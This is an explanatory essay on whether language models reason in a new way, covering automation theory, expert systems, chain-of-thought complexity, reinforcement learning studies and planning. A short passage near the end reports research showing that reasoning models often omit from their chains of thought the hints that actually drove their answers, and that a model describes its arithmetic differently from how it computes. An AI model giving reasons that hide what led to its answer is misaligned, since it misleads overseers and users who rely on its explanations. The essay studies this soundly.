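# Do AI systems reason in a new way, or only automate?

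## What would make a machine's reasoning new, and what automation means

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and arguments by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, after another. Some researchers hold that the most capable models reason in a way that no earlier computing tool did. Others hold that the models automate more tasks, faster, by recombining what people have written.

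Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that AI systems reason in a new way. They say that a model which writes out steps, tests them and corrects itself does more than retrieve and recombine text, and that its imitation of a person thinking aloud is a valid form of reasoning even without a full grasp of the concepts involved. Enterprise AI World's *LLMs Do Not Reason Like Humans, But They Can Deliver Reasoning-Like Performance* takes the opposite view, arguing that people who reason also justify their conclusions, commit themselves to them and act on them, and that fluent output is not evidence that a model does any of these things.

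Part of this disagreement is about the word "reasoning". Someone could accept that models reason and still see nothing new in it, because the builders of medical programs in the 1970s already described their programs' methods as reasoning. It is also possible to think the models do something unprecedented without calling it reasoning. Deciding whether they do requires comparing them with the older programs, and that comparison needs a few terms.

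A language model is a neural network, which does a large amount of simple arithmetic using billions of adjustable numbers. Its makers train it on a very large body of text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it take many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one.

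### Two senses of automation

In the broad sense, automation is a machine doing any task that a person did or could do. Reasoning by a machine is therefore automation by definition. A model that proves a theorem does a mathematician's job, even if mathematicians had failed to prove it for a century. So no evidence could show that AI has gone "beyond automation" in this sense, and pointing out that it hasn't does little to support the sceptic's case.

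In the narrow sense, automation means that a machine carries out a procedure a person specified in advance. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) starts from a pure example, the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard, and a person had to decide beforehand what the loom would do at each card. Under this definition, the claim that a machine went "beyond automation" can be true or false, because it means that the machine reached its result by a procedure nobody had written for it.

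Language models meet that description. People wrote the training program and the arithmetic that runs the finished model, but no one wrote the procedure it uses to summarise a contract or find a bug. An email filter of the late 1990s that learned to spot spam from labelled messages also meets the description. Machines went beyond automation in the narrow sense decades ago, so this alone can't separate a frontier model from all earlier machines.

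A productivity gain, by contrast, means more output of the same kind for the same labour, time or money. A law office that handles twice as many contracts per lawyer has become more productive, however the machine works. Productivity can rise enormously without any new ability, and it can take a long time for a new ability to show up in the output figures.

### Routine tasks and Polanyi's paradox

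Autor and his co-authors wanted to explain why demand for educated workers rose as computers spread. They divide work into routine and non-routine tasks. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. It is non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. Their examples are driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. They argue that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more valuable in non-routine ones.

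This worked well for the computers of the time. Autor and colleagues used American data on job content from 1960 to 1998 and found that, from the 1970s on, routine work declined while non-routine analytic and interactive work grew. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest, and it was negligible in the 1960s, before most of them had computers. They also wrote, with a "(yet)" that now looks justified, that very few computer technologies could draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments.

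They remark in passing that the cash machine replaced much of a bank teller's job although it could neither check a signature nor make conversation. Engineers can also simplify the surroundings until a task no longer needs the eyes and judgement it seemed to require, which is how machines came to fit windscreens on an assembly line. So a machine that takes over a job has not necessarily acquired the abilities that the person used to do it.

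The category of non-routine work draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver can't turn the skill of driving into a manual, and most people can't say how they recognise a face. Economists call this inability to state the rules for much of what we do Polanyi's paradox. It seemed to limit what computers could do because engineers happened to program them with stated rules, but Polanyi's claim about people doesn't imply that machines need such rules.

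Learning from examples removes the need for anyone to explain how a task is done. To build a cheque reader, engineers collect many images of handwriting with the correct readings. They run the program on the images, measure its errors, adjust its internal numbers slightly to reduce them, and repeat. The finished procedure is stored in those numbers, and the clerks who supplied the readings never had to explain how they read. This weakens the barrier to automation but doesn't remove it, because the method still needs a record of good performance, or at least some way to tell good from bad, and much human skill leaves no record.

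In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested Polanyi's point experimentally. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert mathematics tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and reduced the answers to a three-step procedure. Cho's team gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 real tutoring exchanges, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. People who had never tutored mathematics then each studied one set of guidance and wrote replies to children's mistakes, which the team scored from 0 to 10.

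Without guidance, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' own. The procedure from the interviews reduced the gap to 0.43, and the guidance that GPT-4o drew from the exchanges made it statistically indistinguishable from zero (the novices scored 0.09 higher). Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any exchanges left a gap of 0.48, no better than the interview procedure, so the benefit came from the examples rather than the model's general knowledge of teaching. This supports Polanyi, but only modestly, because GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the guidance drawn from the exchanges clearly beat the interview procedure only on how caring the replies were, with no reliable difference in usefulness. The experts had described encouraging the student as one option among ten, while the model made it a separate step.

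Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a much bolder conclusion from the same idea. If a set of readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system, the sort of program that engineers built in the 1970s and 1980s from specialists' if-then rules. But expert systems turned out far weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that the abilities language models have beyond those of expert systems are exactly the ones nobody can write down as rules.

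The step about expert systems is weak. The rule sets people managed to write were weaker than language models, but that doesn't show what a far larger rule set could do. The tutoring experiment is also slight evidence against Cheng's thesis, because the model put some unspoken expertise into plain English that novices could use. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that people could not have produced these abilities by writing a rule set of any length they could manage. That claim is probably enough for the question of novelty.

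### Machines that reasoned before language models

In December 1955, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. The National Academies memoir *Allen Newell* describes it as the program usually thought of as the birth of artificial intelligence. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85.

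In *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), their first report on the Logic Theorist, Newell and Simon stressed that the program worked mainly by heuristics similar to those they had observed in people, rather than by the systematic algorithms usual in computing. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, illustrate the difference with a three-dial safe. Trying every combination is an algorithm that will eventually open it, while listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic that is often much quicker but can fail. The Logic Theorist's makers had to give it the heuristics, the axioms, the permitted steps of inference and each theorem in logical notation, which the program then used to search for a proof.

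Later theorem provers searched better and faster but required much the same from their users. In 1996 one of them, William McCune's EQP, proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s. That proof counts against the claim that no machine found anything new before language models.

Expert systems needed knowledge of a subject, which logic could not provide. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, kept its medical knowledge as if-then rules, separate from the inference engine that applied them. Under one rule, if the organism is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale to 1) that it is a bacteroides. The engine mostly worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked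 for rules that would establish the goal, then sought the facts those rules required by applying further rules or questioning the doctor. This was reasoning in any everyday sense of the word, since the engine chained rules together afresh for each patient and its conclusion was not stored beforehand.

Getting the rules was the slow part. *Knowledge Engineering*, a later chapter of the same book, describes the process. The medical expert told an engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken. If something had, the two discussed it and started again. If not, the expert tried new cases until a problem turned up, and then they started again. MYCIN's builders considered the time this took one of the key problems in building an expert system. They had assumed that an expert could always add a rule without looking at the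 others, but they found that seeing similar rules first helped some experts, largely because it was hard to decide how much weight to give a new one.

Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the rest of the history as a series of bottlenecks, each something people had to supply by hand. From the late 1980s, machine learning automated the writing of rules. To predict pneumonia, a team could give a program old patient records and let it find the relationships. But someone still had to choose the features, the terms used to describe each case to the program. A scan had to be entered as terms like "inflammation", and a doctor's notes as a condensed list. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, removed much of that labour by working from raw images, sound and text.

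With language models, people now need to do almost no preparation for any single task, and a user can describe the case in a paragraph. But people still contribute a great deal. They wrote the text that the model trained on, which is why the objection that it only recombines existing material is a serious one, and they usually choose the problem.

### Four meanings of "new in kind"

Calling the reasoning of frontier models new in kind could mean that the models compute things no earlier machine could. Three more promising meanings are formulation, generality and origination.

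The claim about computing is false. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, given the right program, can imitate all the others. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and language models run on ordinary computers. To produce a token, the hardware multiplies and adds a finite list of numbers at limited precision, which yields a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one using a random number generator, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A Turing machine can carry out each of those operations, and random choices don't let a machine compute any additional functions. A computer from the 1950s would have given the same answers if it had enough extra memory and a few million years to run.

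Writing out intermediate steps first, in a chain of thought, does not take a model beyond what a Turing machine can compute. It does let the model solve a strictly larger class of problems than answering in a single step, according to a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that Kempt and Lavie cite.

This argument is sound but settles very little, because it applies to every program ever run. If it proved that language models were nothing new, it would prove the same of MYCIN, chess programs and web browsers. Turing's result is about which programs are possible, while the dispute is about which programs people have managed to obtain and what those programs can do within a human lifetime.

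Formulation means turning a problem stated in ordinary language into a solvable form and choosing a method. With the older machines, a person did this. Somebody had to write the theorem in logical notation before the Logic Theorist could start, and a doctor using MYCIN had to describe the patient in the terms its rules used. In many fields, formulation takes most of the skill, and the solving that follows is close to clerical. If a model can turn a doctor's untidy notes, or a manager's vague complaint about a delivery schedule, into a problem that a solver can accept, it has done work that the earlier tools left to their users.

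Generality means that one system handles many unrelated kinds of problem without anyone rebuilding it for each. Dhar points out that a pneumonia predictor trained on one hospital's records might not even transfer to the hospital next door. MYCIN's makers did adapt their engine to other subjects, in a version called EMYCIN, but each new subject required a new set of rules and another round of the cycle between expert and engineer. A sceptic can fairly answer that a large collection of narrow skills is still just a collection of tools. If a language model were only that, its generality would be a convenience. Generality is more than a convenience when a single problem needs several skills at once and nobody planned the combination, such as a legal question that depends on a point of chemistry.

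Origination means reaching a result that people had sought and not found, or had not thought of. Ada Lovelace denied in 1843 that a machine could originate anything, and many people still feel that she was right. But taken literally, the definition includes the Logic Theorist's proof of Theorem 2.85, and it certainly includes the result from McCune's EQP, so machines were originating results before the 2020s. These results differ in how much anyone wanted them and how much of the route a person had already marked out. People had posed the conjecture EQP worked on, chosen its formal language and designed its search method. A machine that also found its own method would combine origination with formulation, which would be much more surprising than either alone.

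### When a difference of degree is one of kind

Formulation, generality and origination all come in degrees, so a sceptic can always describe a new ability as more of an old one. Sometimes that is fair. For example, an electronic calculator does sums that clerks once did with pencils, and an employer who wanted more sums could have hired more clerks.

A reasonable test for new reasoning is whether more of the older method could feasibly have produced the same result. In the case of the CYC project, it clearly could not. Its designers set out in the 1980s to give a machine common sense by writing it down explicitly, piece by piece, but Dhar records that this did not work as they had hoped. Adding rules made the expert system bigger but did not enable it to follow an ordinary conversation. The difference between CYC and a language model therefore seems to be one of kind, even though a Turing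 machine could run both.

The answer can also depend on whether we describe a machine's mechanism or the tasks it can do. Autor and colleagues say that Jacquard's loom already had the two basic traits of ordinary computers, which are executing stored instructions and acting on symbols. The biggest change was that computing power became more than a trillion times cheaper. But they also describe a "qualitative enlargement" in what machines can do, because computers can store, retrieve and act on information, and so could take over many information-processing tasks that had historically resisted mechanisation. These claims are consistent because the mechanism differed in degree, while the set of tasks differed in kind.

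How suddenly an ability appears is a poorer guide to whether it is new. Cheng compares training a language model to an apprentice's flash of insight, a phase transition after which the skill is there. Some abilities may arrive that way. But a benchmark that marks each answer only right or wrong can show a jump even when the underlying ability grew smoothly. And an ability that took decades to develop could still be unlike anything before it.

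A better sign is that the tool no longer needs any human contribution. If a tool needs ten minutes of an expert's time before every use, cutting that to one minute saves money, but people without an expert still can't use it. Cutting it to zero means they can. When a language model and an older program do the same job, it therefore helps to ask what the older program could do with more time, computers and staff. If it could catch up with more time and computers alone, the model has brought a productivity gain. If it could do nothing until somebody put the problem into its language, the model has done something the older program could not, even if a competent person could have done it in an afternoon.

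## How a frontier model reasons, and what training adds

### Predicting the next token

Developers build a frontier model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did a simple version of this by hand in 1948. To imitate English, he opened a book at random, read until he found the word he had just written, and copied down the word that followed. The result, which Williamson reprints in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Each pair of adjacent words is plausible, but the whole is nonsense because he chose each word using only the one before it.

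Counting longer sequences doesn't solve the problem, since most of them have never occurred before. When Williamson wrote his lecture, a Google search found no page containing the words "tickled an echidna". A program that predicts text well therefore has to generalise from sequences that are similar in some useful way, rather than just look up what came next last time.

The transformer is the kind of network that does this best. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention replaces each vector with a weighted mix of information from its own position and earlier ones. The weights depend on how well the vectors match. A small network then transforms each result separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

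Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers by the same cycle of measuring and reducing errors that produces a cheque reader. Here the error is called the loss, and it is averaged over many tokens. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69. Williamson gives the example of a small transformer trained on Shakespeare and prompted with "To be or not". After 200 rounds of adjustment it produced nearly random letters, and after 2,400 it produced "To be or not to be some of you shall know".

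Prediction is often a shallow task, but it can depend on following an argument. Williamson also shows a page from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry, cut off just before the name of a point in a proof. A reader who doesn't know the subject can guess that a point comes next, but one who can follow the previous page can be almost certain which point. Williamson concludes that any system very good at prediction must have some sort of understanding, and so isn't a "stochastic parrot". That goes a little far, because the loss is an average and most tokens in most texts are easy to predict. A model could have a low loss and still do badly on the few tokens that depend on following a proof. The example does show that the task itself doesn't limit a model to surface patterns.

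### Why writing out steps matters

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, no matter how long the problem is. Before producing the next token, it can do a huge number of operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

Suppose there are five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and someone calls out a series of swaps. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping positions 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, and swapping 1 and 5 gives ECADB. After a thousand swaps, which cup is in the first position? A person would update the row a thousand times to find out. A team could be faster if one helper combined the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while another combined the next two, and so on, and they then combined the results in pairs until one was left. This takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length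 of the series, but the transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Complexity theorists describe this limit with classes of circuits. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length and a gate may take a majority vote among many inputs. Standard models of a transformer that answers at once, with realistic numerical precision, stay inside TC0. NC1 contains the problems that simpler gates can solve when the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the helpers' rounds do. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 are different, which is a standard conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups through a series of any length without writing something down. (With four cups there is an algebraic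 shortcut, and the argument fails.)

If the model writes out the row after every swap, it only has to work out one easy swap at a time. More generally, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with T written steps can reproduce any circuit of T logic gates. It can compute one gate per step, write down the value, and read it back when a later gate uses it.

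Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute with a given number of steps. If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add very little. If they grow in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any finite-state machine, which includes the cups. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with an earlier result of this sort, about a particular problem in modular arithmetic.

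Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object problem, using arbitrary rearrangements instead of single swaps. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. With written steps, the models solved it, even with few layers. A control model that received all the intermediate arrangements as extra answers during training, but could not write them down and read them back, also failed. Written steps therefore help mainly by giving the model somewhere to store a result, rather than by providing more information to learn from.

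These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's result depends on an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. They also say that running a large model for polynomially many steps is probably impractical. The theorems allow inputs of any length, whereas a real model has a maximum, such as the 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) mention in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

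A next-token predictor can carry out a long chain of dependent steps if it writes out the intermediate ones. For the question of novelty, the theorems matter mainly because they remove the objection that it can't. But any laptop can also solve the problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time, so the theorems don't show that the steps themselves are unprecedented.

### Rewarding correct answers

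Researchers first got chains of thought by adding an instruction such as "let's think step by step", which they found from 2022 raised scores in arithmetic and logic. But Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the original GPT-4 gained less and less from longer chains when users simply asked it to think for longer. The models had learned from finished textbook solutions and forum posts, which seldom record false starts.

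The next advance was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI released o1, its first model of this type, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's method rewards only the final answer, without grading the steps that led to it. This works for verifiable tasks, where a program can compare a number with the known answer or run code against tests.

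In a simplified round of training, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight, and a checker gives each a score of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Repeating this over many thousands of problems produces models that write much longer chains of reasoning, check their work and go back when something fails.

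Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding a model only for correct answers favours sound reasoning over lucky guessing on average, provided that sound chains of reasoning reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. That assumption is mild, but it may not hold for a problem where a bad shortcut works nearly every time.

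A more serious weakness is that the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail. Every reward is then 0, so the average is 0 and every solution scores 0. The model therefore learns only from problems it already solves sometimes.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability or draws it out

That weakness suggests that pretraining may have supplied all of a reasoning model's ability, and that reinforcement learning only makes the model use it more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained with reinforcement learning against their base models (the same models before that training), giving each many tries at mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

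They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per try will usually fail if it gets only one, but in 256 tries it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning raised the chance per try from 1% to 50%, pass@256 would rise only from about 92% to nearly 100%. If the base model could never solve a problem, its pass@k on that problem would be zero for any k.

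With one try per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of tries (k) rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. In one training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

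A base model given hundreds of tries could guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest questions it had answered correctly in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one chain of thought was sound. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole curve above the base model's.

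Other studies support this. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that leaves the base model unchanged and repeatedly resamples passages of its output, favouring those the model assigns higher probability. With one try per problem, this nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kinds of problems used in training, and sometimes beat it on others. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that after reinforcement learning, models lost verified solutions for more questions than they gained them for, at the numbers of tries tested.

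Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k is the wrong measure. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning were correct, using another language model as the judge and checking its reliability by hand. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base at every k up to 1,024, because the base model had often reached right answers through faulty steps. This is hard to reconcile with the 24 sound cases out of 25, but Yue's group read solutions to fairly easy problems and needed only one good chain per problem. Its hand check on AIME covered only six or seven problems per model. The reply probably does more to weaken the claim that training narrows a model's range than the claim that the base model already had most of the ability.

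Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Liu and colleagues argued in their 2025 ProRL paper that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model could not, even with extensive sampling. Four of the same researchers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so the two views don't come from entirely separate groups. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both. Continuing training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, even when the scoring ignored formatting. But when the researchers gave the base version of one small model 64 tries at each of 29 problems that the model had got right only after training, it solved all 29.

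*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed accounting so far of what training adds. It compares 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics, and splits each gain into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing is reaching an answer before the token limit, and reliability is being right more often once finished. Reach is solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the reverse. With tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. On a set of problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models reached 0.80 when they could write 64,000 tokens. When models had enough tokens to finish, the gain was mostly reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics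 problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of those wins survived resampling or a careful reading.

Against this, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, set up a case where they could see everything the model had learned. They invented a small language of rewriting rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and pretrained a transformer on chains of single rewrites. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to one symbol, rewarding only the correct final symbol. The hardest strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within the limit of 256 tokens. On the two hardest groups, the pretrained model failed every problem in 1,024 tries, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 tries.

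The trained model did this by inventing shortcuts and reusing them. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", it could reduce "bae" directly to "a". Qwen3-4B, a real language model, did the same when simplifying logic circuits. In 7 of 9 cases, it applied a correct shortcut that the training had never shown or required. However, the problems were hard because of the token limit. Qwen3-4B already solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, so a larger one might have let it finish many of the others by plain steps. Still, combining known steps into a valid shortcut that nobody demonstrated is a new method, though a modest one.

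These findings conflict less than they appear to once we account for what the base model starts with. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question can't be answered without knowing this. In experiments with three small models, mastering every individual skill was not enough, because reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen if a model never combined the skills into a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough to get reinforcement learning started. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did something similar with real mathematics problems. In each round, they picked about 20 problems at or just past the edge of what the model could solve in 256 tries, showed it a teacher's solutions, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning.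 Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The model did not improve entirely on its own, since the teacher supplied the missing idea, but it needed very little teaching.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when it begins. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers applied it directly to a half-trained model and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they first trained the model on written solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable at what it could already do.

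For small open models, the evidence on balance favours Yue's view that the usual training recipe mostly makes existing ability more reliable. Extending this conclusion to frontier models is a guess, because none of the models compared had more than 32 billion parameters, and the companies that build frontier models spend far more on this stage of training and publish little about it.

Dependability is also a substantial gain. Giving the base model 256 tries works only if something can pick out the right answer, and most questions people ask have no answer key. The gain also grows with the number of steps in a task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a chain of 20 steps about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore often brings a productivity gain where a checker exists,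 because the base model could close the gap with more computing alone, and something closer to a new ability where none does.

Either way, the dispute is about which stage of training produced the ability, and it leaves the comparison with older tools largely unaffected.

### Memorised answers and learned procedures

A better question for the sceptic is whether the model stored answers from the text or learned general methods for finding them. It is hard to tell which from test scores, so some researchers look inside the network.

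Small networks give the clearest results. Williamson describes one that researchers trained to add whole numbers modulo 113, where counting starts over at 0 after 112, much as a clock starts over after 12. When they analyzed the trained network, they found that it had learned a version of the Fourier transform, a standard way of breaking a signal into waves, and was adding numbers by combining rotations. Nobody had given it that method, which isn't how people learn addition at school.

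Large models are harder to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traced how groups of internal signals influenced one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and signals for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When they replaced those signals with signals for California, it answered Sacramento. A stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not have produced that change, so the model was using an intermediate fact, that Dallas is in Texas, without writing it down.

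The researchers also found that the model can plan ahead. When asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model had signals for "rabbit" active before it began the second line, which it then wrote to lead up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the signal, the line ended in "habit" instead. So although the model produces one token at a time, it can choose a word several words before writing it. The researchers warned that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases show what the model can do but not what it usually does.

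In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which of five million pretraining documents most influenced two models' answers. The influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not the answers to simple mathematical problems. For those, they tended to show how to solve that type of problem, through a formula or a piece of code, and the same documents influenced the answers to many problems that differed only in their numbers.

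This is good evidence against the crudest version of the recombination view, in which a model stitches together answers it has seen. It doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which the model recombines procedures that came from people. But a student who learns from a textbook how to find the slope of a line also gets the procedure from someone else, and we don't usually say that the student only recombines the textbook. The study used elementary mathematics and models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, so it leaves open how far a model can go beyond the procedures in its data.

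### How far the written steps reflect the computation

A chain of thought sometimes has to be close to a transcript of how the model reached its answer. If a problem needs more successive operations than the model's layers can provide, as with a long series of swaps, the model has to write down the intermediate results and use them in later steps. Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model did no better when it wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning than when it answered immediately, so the content of the steps mattered as well as their number.

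When a model can solve a problem in a single pass, the text it writes need not match how it computed the answer. Anthropic's researchers saw this when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of signals inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition differently from how it does it, probably because the explanations in its training text were written for schoolchildren.

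Reasoning models do this too. In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the chain of thought gave other reasons for the answer.

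Much of the second-guessing in a model's reasoning can also be padding, even when it looks like careful deliberation. Yang ran a small experiment in which reinforcement learning halved the number of words like "wait" and "actually" in a model's solutions, while its accuracy stayed the same on problems it finished both before and after the training.

Whether a model's stated reasons led to its answer matters more in some uses than in others. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of how the model produced it, and a proof assistant can check every line. A doctor reading a model's reasons for a diagnosis is in a worse position, because the listed symptoms may support the diagnosis without having led the model to it.

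## Planning: language models against classical planners

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It is useful for comparing language models with older tools because planning programs have existed for more than fifty years, and a simple program can check whether a plan works. The most basic version, classical planning, assumes that the starting situation is completely described and that actions have predictable results.

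### How a classical planner works

A person first describes the problem in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the kinds of objects, the facts that can hold and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A task file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

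*Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-block example in which the obvious order fails. Block C sits on A, while A and B sit on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The preconditions for moving B from the table onto C are that B is on the table and that nothing is on B or C. The move makes "B is on C" true and makes "B is on the table" and "nothing is on C" false.

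Three moves are possible at the start: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. A planner could try all three, then every move possible from each result, and so on. That is manageable with three blocks, which have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have almost 59 million. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, and explore the most promising states first.

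A crude heuristic counts the goal facts that are still false. The starting state scores 2. Moving B onto C lowers the score to 1, so the search tries that first. It then gets stuck, because A is at the bottom of a tower and the only legal move is to take B off again. The right first move is to put C on the table, even though this leaves the score at 2. Once the search returns to that move, putting B on C and then A on B reaches the goal. Better heuristics make fewer mistakes of this kind.

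### The argument that language models can't plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made the best-known case against language models as planners in *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. He described what they do as "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they produce text resembling the plans in their training data without working out whether the steps fit together. That text may contain a great deal of knowledge about what a plan should include, which is enough for something like a wedding plan that nobody will follow exactly. The three-block problem requires the separate skill of ordering steps so that none interferes with another. He thought that many papers reporting planning ability had tested only knowledge of what plans include, or had relied on a person to fix the order.

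His group tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, the general version of the block problem, and about 30% of its plans were correct. When they renamed the actions and objects, its accuracy fell sharply.

This test, called obfuscation, works because the names don't affect the formal problem. If "unstack" becomes "qvx" everywhere, every precondition and effect stays in place, and the same plans solve the problem. A classical planner only matches symbols, so its search doesn't change. A model that reasons from the stated rules should also cope, though perhaps more slowly, while one that relies on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse.

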